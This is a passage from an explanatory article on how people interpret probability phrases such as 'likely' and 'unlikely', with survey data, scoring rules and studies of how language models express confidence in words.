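# Expressing uncertainty in words: how readers interpret probability phrases and how language models can learn to use them

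## Basic terms: confidence, calibration and probability words

Probability words are words and phrases that convey how probable something is, such as "likely" or "a small chance". Doctors use them in a prognosis, intelligence agencies and climate scientists use them in formal reports, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use them in answers that may be wrong. Probability words are a type of hedge, which is any wording that weakens a speaker's commitment to a statement. "I think the shop closes at six" also contains a hedge, although it names no degree of probability.

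A probability word expresses a speaker's degree of confidence without giving a number. A reader who has to make a decision based on that word converts it back into a probability, at least roughly, and the result may not match the speaker's confidence. Psychologists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s. With language models it is also an engineering problem, because developers can estimate a model's confidence without asking it to state that confidence, and can train it to choose different words.

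### Four quantities and three links

Suppose an engineer is 80% confident that a bridge will reopen by June and writes that it will "probably" reopen by then. The reader's number, meaning the probability a reader takes the statement to convey, might be 65%. How often such statements are true is a separate quantity. It can't be measured from a single bridge, which either reopens by June or does not, so someone has to collect many statements that the engineer made with the same confidence and count how many came true.

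*Calibration* is the match between confidence and truth. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, write it as a condition on a confidence score:

P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q

If a speaker is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *Faithfulness* is how closely the confidence expressed by the wording matches the speaker's actual confidence. *Interpretation* is how the reader turns the wording into a probability, and it succeeds when that probability is the one the speaker meant.

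Each link can fail while the others hold. A doctor who feels 90% sure, says "almost certainly" and is right 60% of the time is overconfident, but the word is faithful to the doctor's confidence and the patient may understand it perfectly. A consultant who is 60% sure, and right in 60% of such cases, but writes "almost certainly" to please a client is well calibrated but unfaithful. The bridge engineer may be right in 80% of such cases and choose an honest word, and the reader may still infer a probability 15 points lower than the engineer meant.

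Errors can also cancel. If a model is 90% confident by some internal measure, is right 70% of the time, and writes "probably", a reader who takes the word to mean 70% gets the correct number, even though the word understates the model's confidence. Faithful wording is therefore not always accurate. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) draws the same distinction. Its "faithful calibration" compares wording with the model's intrinsic confidence, whereas calibration in the traditional sense compares confidence with correctness. Usage varies, however, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean how well a stated confidence accounts for the true outcome. Like calibration, this is a comparison with truth, but it is made for one answer at a time.

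### Internal and verbalized confidence

Experimenters mostly have to ask people how confident they are, but a language model's confidence can also be measured in other ways. *Internal confidence* is how sure a model is by some measure other than its own statement. The two most common measures are token probabilities and agreement across repeated answers.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one and treat the largest as the model's confidence. They also measure confidence by agreement, asking the same question ten times. If seven of the ten answers are B, the model's answer is B, with confidence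 0.7. Confidence is harder to measure in free text. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of asking for the capital of Germany. Several word sequences can mean "Berlin", so the probability of one sequence is not the probability of that meaning.

*Verbalized confidence* is confidence expressed in a model's output. It is numeric when the output includes something like "Confidence: 0.78" and linguistic when it includes a hedge such as "I am not very sure". Before anyone can compare a hedge with a record of right and wrong answers, someone has to assign it a number. Wang and Zhang list the usual ways of doing this: values from human annotators, a mapping learned from a small set of examples, or another language model acting as judge. Each method depends on a human or model reader's interpretation of the phrase, so a bad score for linguistic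 confidence may reflect poorly assigned numbers as well as a bad choice of words.

### Measuring the match with truth

Three measures recur in this research. Each is computed over N answers, where cᵢ is the confidence attached to answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

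ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k. In plain words, it is the average gap between how sure the model was and how often it was right.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, takes one correct and one incorrect answer at random and compares their confidences, c₊ and c₋:

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ · P(c₊ = c₋)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would sharply increase the ECE of an accurate, well-calibrated model but leave its AUROC unchanged.

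**The Brier score**, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

or the average squared distance between the confidence and what happened. Lower is better, and anyone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25.

None of these measures is enough by itself. A model that is right on 60% of questions and states "60%" every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score of 0.24 reflects this problem. *Calibration in Context* (2026) shows why by splitting the expected Brier score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves. For this model, miscalibration and discrimination are both zero, so the uncertainty accounts for the full 0.24.

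Two confidence signals from a real model can also rank forecasts equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared two such signals from one language model trained to forecast events. One was the probability the model stated at the end of its answer, and the other came from a probe, a small statistical model that uses the network's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is correct. Over 3,020 forecasts the two had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and that of the stated probabilities was 0.093. Forecasts that the model stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. On that test the stated probabilities ranked the forecasts reasonably well but were too high at the upper end, which relabelling could in principle correct. Relabelling would not have fixed the weaker ranking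 on questions from one outside news source, where the AUROC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.587.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from models' internal activations. The models it studied encode a well-calibrated estimate of their own accuracy along one direction in their activations, and their verbalized confidence along another that is nearly perpendicular to it. A model can therefore contain information about its accuracy that barely affects the confidence number it states.

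Whether internal or verbalized confidence is better calibrated can depend on how each is measured. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across samples, hedges and stated percentages. When the researchers removed the answer options and let some of the models write freely, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities (expected calibration error, or ECE, of 0.490 against 0.537, both poor), apparently because token probabilities in free text partly measure fluency. Even the token probabilities for the option letters changed with the format. Their mean ECE was 0.11 when the model simply answered and 0.28 when it also had to produce a hedge. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. The dependence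 on method is more important than the figures, because any claim that a model's words are unfaithful is relative to the chosen internal measure.

### The cost of a misread probability

The Brier score also puts a price on the last link, from word to reader. Let p be the true chance that a statement is correct and q the probability the reader acts on. With chance p the statement is correct and the reader's penalty is (1 − q)²; otherwise the penalty is q². Bröcker (2009), in *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression*, writes the expected score as the weighted sum:

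s(q, p) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

A reader who had the right number would score s(p, p) = p − p². Subtracting gives the excess cost of the misreading:

s(q, p) − s(p, p) = q² − 2pq + p² = (q − p)²

The excess is zero only when q equals p. That makes the Brier score *strictly proper*, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. The square also means that a misreading of 20 points costs four times as much as one of 10. (Some authors, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add up the squared errors for "correct" and "incorrect" separately, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question.)

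Suppose a model attaches "probably" to 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and readers take the word to mean 70%. The readers' penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, on each of the 90 correct answers and 0.7², or 0.49, on each of the 10 wrong ones, which averages 0.13. If they had read the word as 90%, the average would have been 0.09. The difference is 0.04, which is (0.7 − 0.9)².

The model in this example is consistent, since it uses one word for one level of reliability. A researcher who assigns 90% to "probably" would find an ECE of zero, while one who assigns 70%, as the readers do, would find 0.20. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) shows that when a forecaster uses only a few distinct levels, the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term, here 0.04, and a refinement term, here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The calibration term would fall to zero if readers took "probably" to mean 90%. The refinement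 term can be reduced only if the model can separate its 90 good answers from its 10 bad ones and use different words for them. Real readers also disagree about what "probably" means, and because the penalty is a square, this disagreement raises the average penalty even if their mean reading is correct.

Whether an excess Brier score of 0.04 is large depends on the decision. Suppose a reader has 100 answers, of which 10% are wrong. Each wrong answer the reader relies on costs 1 unit, and checking an answer costs 0.2 units and always catches the error. A reader who thinks 30% are wrong will check them all and spend 20 units, while relying on them unchecked would lose only 10. If checking cost 0.05, the reader should check at either error rate, and if it cost 0.5, at neither. The misreading therefore does harm only when checking costs between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaged over all checking costs from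 0 to 1, the loss is 0.02 per answer, which is half the excess Brier score. The two are related because the Brier score, as Gneiting and Raftery describe it, gives equal weight to every such cost ratio. A hospital whose decisions all have similar cost ratios might reasonably want a different weighting.

### Why people use words at all

Many people would rather express a probability in words, even though the obvious way to avoid this problem is to state the number. Words come more easily. Juanchich and Sirota's *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* cites estimates that English speakers learn "maybe" at about four and a half years old and "percent" at about eight. It also reports an older survey in which 50 of 66 Norwegian family physicians preferred to describe a flu vaccine's chances of success in words.

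A single percentage can also imply more precision than the speaker has. Some of the apparent preference for words seems to be a preference for vagueness, since most experiments compared vague words with exact numbers. Juanchich and Sirota describe a set of studies that offered a vague number instead, such as "a likelihood of 30%–40%", and most participants chose the number. In Juanchich and Sirota's own three experiments, people used words more often overall, especially for uncertainty due to gaps in their own knowledge, and turned to numbers for uncertainty due to variation in outcomes. That difference was much smaller when the researchers held precision constant.

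People can also be vague for self-serving reasons. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) found that giving senders an incentive to persuade made them 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers.

Most senders prefer to convey uncertainty in words, while most recipients prefer to get it in numbers. Dhami and Mandel call this the "preference paradox" in their 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. In some early studies, the same participants preferred words when speaking and numbers when listening. The pattern has exceptions. Physicians, for instance, lean less towards words when a drug's side effect is severe. Newer studies find that recipients prefer either precise numbers or a combination of words and numbers, and people reading about food-safety risks preferred a single figure even to a numeric range.

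## How readers turn probability words into numbers

Readers who would prefer a number often get only a word and have to supply the number themselves. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people do this, mostly by showing them a word and asking what probability it conveys. Average answers are similar from group to group, but individuals within each group differ widely, and the average answer for a word can shift by 20 percentage points when the word describes a different event.

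### Three ways to measure a word's meaning

The quickest method is to ask readers for a single best estimate, such as 70% for "likely". One person can rate dozens of words this way, and averages are easy to compare between groups. But a single figure doesn't show the range of probabilities the word covers for that person, and people round their answers. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski reports that more than half of the estimates in an online quiz were multiples of 10, and that one participant in five rounded every answer.

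Asking readers for the lowest, best and highest percentages they would accept for a probability word shows how wide a range it covers for each of them. Someone who answers 55%, 70% and 85% for "likely" finds the word vague, even if everyone else gives the same three figures. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which people gave only the lowest and highest figures. The median range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost impossible" and "almost certain", and over 50 points wide for "possible".

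A range has sharp edges, however. It counts 55% as fully "likely" and 54% as not likely at all. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, removed the edges with a *membership function*, a curve that shows how well each probability from 0 to 1 fits a given word. The curve is at 0 for probabilities that the word does not cover, at 1 for those it definitely covers, and somewhere between for the rest. One reader's curve for "likely" might have these values (the figures are invented):

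| Probability | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

This reader thinks 70% fits "likely" perfectly, 80% fits it nearly as well and 50% fits it poorly. The values measure how well each percentage fits the word, so they don't have to add up to 1. The 0.8 under 80% means that 80% fits "likely" well, not that someone who says "likely" has an 80% chance of meaning 80%.

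The curve has a peak, here at 70%, and a weighted average. With μ(p) for the membership of probability p, the average is

W = Σ p · μ(p) / Σ μ(p) = 2.16 / 3 = 0.72

It lies slightly above the peak because the curve falls more gently on the high side. The spread around W works like a standard deviation:

V = √( Σ (p − W)² · μ(p) / Σ μ(p) ) ≈ 0.11

A cut-off turns the curve back into a range. The listed probabilities with a membership of at least 0.5 run from 60% to 80%.

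Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, obtained such curves without using numerals. They showed 20 graduate students spinners on a computer screen, each a circle with a red and a yellow sector, so that the students judged probabilities by eye. In the direct task, the student moved an arrow along a line to show how well a phrase described the chance of one spinner landing on yellow. In the comparison task, the student saw two spinners and moved the arrow towards the one that the phrase described better. For six spinners, the direct task takes six judgments per phrase and the comparison task takes 15. For a given student and phrase, the two tasks produced curves of similar shape, but the direct curves were broader, and the researchers suspected that the narrower comparison curves were more accurate.

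These curves also predict what people do in other tasks, which suggests that they are more than a by-product of the rating method. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which people picked the larger of two probabilities as fast as they could, each given in words or numerals. A model that included membership functions predicted the reaction times 70% better than one that did not. In another experiment, people's bids for lotteries broadly matched their curves for the phrases that described the odds. The method's main drawback is that it takes many judgments, so the large surveys use best estimates instead.

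### What groups of readers say on average

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people what probability each of 41 phrases conveyed. The probabilities people gave for opposite phrases did not add up to 1. For example, they put "quite likely" at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11 rather than 0.21.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found the same asymmetry with 18 expressions. They measured each one in three ways: the best single number, the range of acceptable numbers, and, starting from the numbers, which expressions suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The results were highly consistent across the methods. Expressions built on "likely" meant the same, numerically, as those built on "probable", and positive expressions were closer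 to 50% than their negatives, except for those that used the word "chance". (Positive and negative phrases also differ in directionality, meaning which outcome they draw attention to.)

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, but "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. Mosteller and Youtz also proposed that adding "very" halves a phrase's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and that negating it gives a phrase half that distance from the opposite end. "Quite likely", at 0.79, is 21 percentage points below certainty, so "quite unlikely" should be about 10.5 points above zero, which is almost exactly what Lichtenstein and Newman had found.

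Their data may have helped to produce the rule, so newer figures make a fairer test. In Kucharski's quiz, the mean for "likely" was 72.6%. If "highly" works like "very", the rule predicts 86.3% for "highly likely", close to the quiz mean of 85.3%. It predicts 14.3% for "improbable", based on 71.4% for "probable", and the quiz figure was 13.4%. The rule is less accurate for "unlikely", predicting 13.7% when the quiz figure was 19%.

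The quiz had 5,174 participants, whereas the largest open data set Kucharski had found before covered just over 100 people. *CAPphrase* explains that participants first compared pairs of phrases, then gave a number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases in random order. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the figures below from the published data. The last column leaves out the lowest 10% and highest 10% of answers.

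| Phrase | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 94.0% | 5.8 | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 85.3% | 10.9 | 75–95% |
| Very good chance | 80% | 79.2% | 9.9 | 70–90% |
| Likely | 75% | 72.6% | 10.3 | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 71.4% | 12.0 | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 57.0% | 20.5 | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 50% |
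| Might happen | 40% | 40.0% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 19.0% | 11.3 | 5–30% |
| Improbable | 10% | 13.4% | 11.6 | 1–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 9.2% | 12.4 | 1–20% |

Some of the standard deviations are probably too high. Kucharski's analysis drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, because some participants may have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Thimons kept those answers, which would explain why "highly unlikely" has a larger standard deviation than "unlikely" but a narrower middle range.

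The participants were volunteers, two thirds of whom lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and most were native English speakers, so they don't represent readers in general. But within the sample, background made little difference. For the same phrase, Americans gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as Britons did, and people aged 55 to 64 gave estimates about 0.97 times as high as people aged 35 to 44 did.

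Other surveys give similar values. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), an online survey of mainly undergraduates, found the same medians for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "very good chance". In *How likely is likely?*, by the polling company YouGov, Britons rated words from 0 to 10, and "likely" averaged 6.65. If read as 66.5%, that average is about six points below the quiz mean.

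*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), the broadest attempt to pool the older studies, combined 21 articles from 1967 to 2018 and calculated means for 35 phrases, from 7.24% for "impossible" to 94.79% for "definite". For 29 of the 35, however, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. This does not refute Mosteller and Youtz, since a statistically significant difference can be only a few points wide. The studies also sampled different groups, including nurses, auditors and students, and used the phrases to describe different things, from side effects to gambles. Means near the ends of the scale can be misleading. Nobody can answer less than 0%, so every reader who takes "impossible" loosely pushes its mean up.

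### Shared order, different numbers

Readers almost anywhere will understand that "likely" is stronger than "possible", but they agree less on how much stronger. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and colleagues, 1986) found that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same medians for 12 expressions. Seven of these had also appeared in an earlier study, where they ranked in the same order but had different numbers. Vogel and colleagues cite a similar result for British, Greek and Malaysian samples, which ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but assigned them considerably different numbers.

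Individual readers differ more than groups do. The middle 80% of answers for "likely" spans 25 percentage points in Kucharski's data, and readings ran from 50% to 95% in Reagan and colleagues' study. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, cites readings of "not certain" that ranged from 5% to 70%. Teigen considers only words for the middle and ends of the scale unambiguous, such as "about as likely as not" or "impossible", but the pooled 7% for "impossible" suggests that this slightly overstates their clarity.

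Two people can also give the same best estimate for a word and still understand it differently. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 67% of the curves showing how well "unlikely" fits each probability had a single peak, while 25% kept rising as the probability fell to its lowest values. For people with rising curves, "unlikely" always fit a smaller chance better. For most of the others, a chance could be too small for the word, presumably because they would then have used a stronger one.

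The excess Brier penalty for a misreading, (q − p)², gives a rough idea of what this disagreement costs. Averaged over many readers of a statement whose true chance is p, it becomes

average excess = (mean reading − p)² + variance of the readings

A writer who knows the mean reading of each word and uses the word only for that probability can bring the first term to zero, but the variance remains. Based on the standard deviations in the table, the variance is about 0.001 for "about even", 0.011 for "likely" and 0.042 for "realistic possibility". The last figure is as large as the loss from the 20-point misreading of "probably" in the earlier example. The writer can reduce it only by choosing a different phrase or adding a number.

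People who use probability phrases tend to underestimate how much readers disagree about what they mean. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65% of them, so the doctors greatly underestimated the disagreement even within their own profession. Wallsten and Budescu call this an "illusion of communication" because both sides think they have understood each other, so neither asks what the other meant.

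Surveys that present words in a bare list may understate how much readers disagree. According to Wallsten and Budescu, two studies, one with political forecasters and one with students, found that people disagreed more about most expressions when the words appeared in a specific context than when they stood alone. When there is a context, readers bring different beliefs about the event, and those beliefs affect the number they infer.

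### Common events and rare ones

One such belief is the *base rate*, or how often events of that kind happen in general. Its effect is easiest to see in people who use a probability word with a fixed meaning every day. In the 1980s, US National Weather Service forecasters could describe a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain only as a "chance", and 10% or 20% only as a "slight chance". Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave professional forecasters statements about medical situations. Wallsten and Budescu report that the forecasters took a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained to mean 39% on average. For a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot, the average was 18%, which would have been a "slight chance" in a rain forecast.

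In the experiment, forecasters who had spent years using a fixed scale for rain did not apply it to medicine. They may well have kept to the scale when they talked about rain, so the experiment supports a narrower claim than Wallsten and Budescu's conclusion that nobody can legislate what words mean.

The two medical events differ in more than their base rates, so Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox ran a second experiment with students. They wrote pairs of scenarios on the same subject, one with a high prior probability and one with a low one, as judged by a separate group. Readings of neutral words such as "possible" and of words above neutral, such as "usually", rose strongly with the base rate. Words below neutral, such as "rarely", moved much less. The readings looked like some kind of average of the word's own meaning and the base rate:

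reading ≈ w · (meaning of the word) + (1 − w) · (base rate)

Suppose a reader takes "possible" to mean 50% on its own and gives that meaning a weight of 0.75, with the other 0.25 going to how often the event happens. The reader then takes "possible" to mean 57.5% for an event that happens 80% of the time, and 40% for one that happens 10% of the time. A word like "rarely" has a weight closer to 1, so its reading depends less on the event's frequency. Later work complicates this difference between high and low words. Wallsten and Budescu cite experiments that varied the number of possible outcomes, and so how probable each one seemed beforehand. In those experiments, low and middle phrases were the most sensitive to that prior probability.

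Readers give the word "probable" a higher number when a forecaster uses it of December snow in the North Carolina mountains than when the forecast is for October. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the speaker has already taken into account. The forecaster has presumably considered the month, so these readers may be counting the season twice. But the word is vague, and a reader who isn't sure whether it means 60% or 80% has some reason to use the season to choose between them. The adjustment is harder to defend when the speaker has better information about the particular case than the reader does, as a doctor with test results usually has.

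### Mild events and severe ones

Readers also tend to infer a higher probability from the same phrase when the event is worse. Weber and Hilton found this with medical scenarios in 1990 and suggested that worry draws attention to higher probabilities. However, serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so severity and base rate are hard to separate in these scenarios. But Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients interpreted probability words similarly whether the side effect of a transfusion was illness or death.

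*Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) compared how people interpret "possibly" when it describes deafness and when it describes insomnia. To control for the base rate, the study used conditions that each affected about 4% of people in France. Participants imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop each condition, then rated how well each of ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. The final sample of 810 excluded 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news. The ratings peaked, on average, at 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

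Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute this eight-point gap to politeness. Doctors sometimes soften bad news, and a patient who suspects this will read "possibly" as a much higher probability. When asked why the doctor had used the word, 60% of participants chose tact for deafness, but only 17% did for insomnia. Those who chose tact had peaks above 0.7 for both conditions, while those who chose uncertainty had peaks of about 0.56. The 43-point difference in how many participants chose tact would account for about seven of the eight points. Among the 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the peaks were almost identical, at 0.56 for deafness and 0.57 for insomnia.

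The explanation fits the numbers well, but participants gave their reason only after rating the probabilities. Some may have given deafness a high probability first and then chosen the reason that fit that rating.

On these figures, the base rate matters more than severity, with a difference of 21 points for "chance" against eight for "possibly". The comparison is rough because the words, events and participants all differed. The life-threatening flu-shot reaction was also far more severe than a sprained ankle. If severity raises readings, it offset part of the base rate's effect, which alone would have been larger than 21 points.

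### Personal vocabularies and translation between them

If each person uses probability words consistently, it should be possible to translate between people who disagree about what the words mean. Rapoport and colleagues measured each student twice, usually a day or two apart, and found that each student's curves were stable but that the curves for the same phrase differed substantially between students. Because the study had only 20 people and an interval of days, it is weak evidence about anyone's usage over months or years. Mosteller and Youtz reviewed studies that found stable average meanings over 20 years, but individuals' usage could have changed even though the averages didn't.

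*Ratings of Orally Presented Verbal Expressions of Probability by a Heterogeneous Sample*, a study of 966 Australian adults and 60 expressions, found unacceptably high variability for most expressions, both between people and within the same person. In a 1988 experiment described by Wallsten and Budescu, participants chose phrases on several occasions to describe the probabilities shown by spinners. In about half the cases, the probabilities for which one person used a phrase varied more than usage varied between people.

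Results like these can occur even when each person's vocabulary is stable, if the words cover wide ranges. Someone whose curve for "likely" runs from 55% to 85% might use the word for a 60% chance on Monday and an 80% chance on Tuesday without changing its meaning. Translation could correct for differences between two people's curves, but it could not recover which part of the curve the speaker had in mind.

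People also choose different phrases to describe the same probability. The 20 participants in the 1988 experiment used 111 different phrases for 11 spinner probabilities. In two experiments, recipients gave a phrase a value closer to 50% than the sender had intended, a pattern called *regressive reading*. One of these experiments also found that people's membership functions were broader for phrases someone else had chosen than for phrases they had chosen themselves.

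Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, tried to reduce communication errors by converting a forecaster's probability phrases into the decision maker's own. For example, if a forecaster calls events with a chance of about 65% "probable", but the decision maker calls them "likely" and uses "probable" only above 80%, the conversion would replace the forecaster's "probable" with "likely". In three studies, participants judged the probabilities of the same events in words and in numbers. Karelitz and Budescu then measured how well two people's phrases for an event matched, with and without conversion. Conversion significantly reduced communication errors in every comparison.

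A converter may not need full membership functions. Vogel and colleagues describe a proposal to match phrases by rank, on the theory that the third-strongest phrase in one person's vocabulary means about the same as the third-strongest in another's, even if the words differ. This method uses the order of the phrases, which is the stable part of the evidence, and each person only has to sort a list. It is less obvious how to match the phrases when one person uses five and another uses twelve.

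Conversion also doesn't account for how the event being described affects a reader's interpretation of a word. If a decision maker takes "likely" to mean 75% for a common event and 60% for a rare one, a converter that always outputs "likely" for the same forecast will be right for one event and wrong for the other. Conversion requires a sample of how both the forecaster and the decision maker use probability words, which a forecaster can collect from a regular client but not from every reader of a published report.

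## What probability words convey besides a probability

A converter that rewords probability phrases for each reader could convey the right number and still change the message. Suppose a reader takes both "there is a small chance of flooding" and "flooding is unlikely" to mean 20%, so the converter replaces the first with the second. The first phrase makes the reader think about how a flood might happen, while the second makes them think about why it probably won't. Readers also use a speaker's choice of phrase to guess what the speaker would advise and whether other experts agree.

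### Phrases that point towards an event or away from it

Probability phrases differ in *directionality*. Positive phrases, such as "a chance" or "possible", draw attention to an event happening, while negative ones, such as "unlikely" or "doubtful", draw attention to it not happening. It doesn't matter whether the event is welcome, so "a high risk of death" is a positive phrase.

Psychologists identify a phrase's directionality with a sentence-completion test. People asked to finish "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …" usually give a reason why a flood might not happen, such as the area being far from the river. After "There is a small possibility that the area will be flooded, because …", most give a reason why one might happen, such as the area being close to the river. Many negative phrases contain a negation, but "the likelihood is low" has none and still leads people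 to give reasons why the event might not happen.

In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) used a multiple-choice version of this test in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. They suspected that negative terms such as "unlikely", which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) prescribes for low probabilities, make climate science seem less settled than it is. In experiment 2, 481 UK residents saw statements with either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility".

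| Experiment 2 | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability readers inferred | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Chose a reason against the event | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Thought the scientist agreed with colleagues | 22% | 47% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that no model projected | 60% | 11% |

For the questions about agreement, participants imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist used the phrase to describe a temperature rise of 3 °C. For the last row, they saw a chart of 200 model projections ranging from 50 to 90 cm and chose a number to complete a sentence about how far the sea would rise.

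The difference in probability can't explain the other answers. Readers gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", so if they had gone by probability alone, "unlikely" should have led to slightly fewer reasons against the event.

However, directionality is a matter of degree. In experiment 1, 91% of participants chose a reason against the event after "unlikely", 43% after "a small probability" and 21% after "a small possibility". Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, asked people to rate how well reasons for and against an event fitted each phrase. Reasons against the event fitted "a small probability" better than reasons for it, but the difference was smaller than for "unlikely".

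Readers may associate "unlikely" with disagreement because people often use negative phrases to correct each other. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people tended to call a 30% probability "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, but "a chance" if the estimate had been 10%. Someone who reads "unlikely" in a climate report might therefore assume that another scientist has estimated a higher probability. That inference is reasonable in conversation, but wrong if the author used the word only because an official scale required it.

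### When wording changes perceived agreement

The imagined discussion may have suggested a dispute, so experiment 3 used newspaper headlines instead, and participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with the forecast. Estimates were again higher for "a small possibility" than for "unlikely". The difference was large for warming in Australia (1.17 standard deviations) but small for falling rainfall in Africa (0.21).

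Experiment 5 attributed the forecast to the IPCC, whose reports summarize evidence that scientists have already reviewed. Each of 802 participants read one of four versions.

| Forecast | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3 °C | Mean concern (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3 °C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
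| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numeric range had much the same effect as the positive phrase. Replacing "unlikely" with "likely … not" did not help. In experiment 4, however, people thought there was more agreement behind "likely" to be less than 2 °C, which contains no "not", than behind "unlikely" to be more than 2 °C. The researchers had also expected the wording to affect how concerned participants were about climate change, but the differences were not statistically significant.

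Experiment 6 had 873 participants, who read either that UK warming by 2100 was "unlikely" to exceed a certain figure or that there was "a small probability" it would. The wording affected perceived agreement among scientists when the figure was 2.3 °C, from a low-emissions scenario, but had no significant effect when it was 4.1 °C or when the forecast was about winter rainfall. Participants generally expected more warming than the low-emissions figure, which suggests a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Someone who expects warming to exceed 2.3 °C will think that "unlikely" is wrong and that few scientists would endorse it. "A small probability" is also lower than this person expects, but it doesn't sound like a denial. If this explanation is right, a negative phrase suggests disagreement mainly when it contradicts what the reader already believes.

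### "Likely" amounts with low probabilities

Studies that put "likely" at about 70% usually concern yes-or-no events, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. In six studies with 2,228 participants, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022, *What is a "likely" amount?*) found that when the word describes an amount, people use it for the most typical part of a distribution, even if that part has a small probability.

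In one of these studies, participants saw a bar chart of the possible costs of a Norwegian road project. One group said whether each of four cost ranges was "likely" or "not likely", and another estimated the probability of each range.

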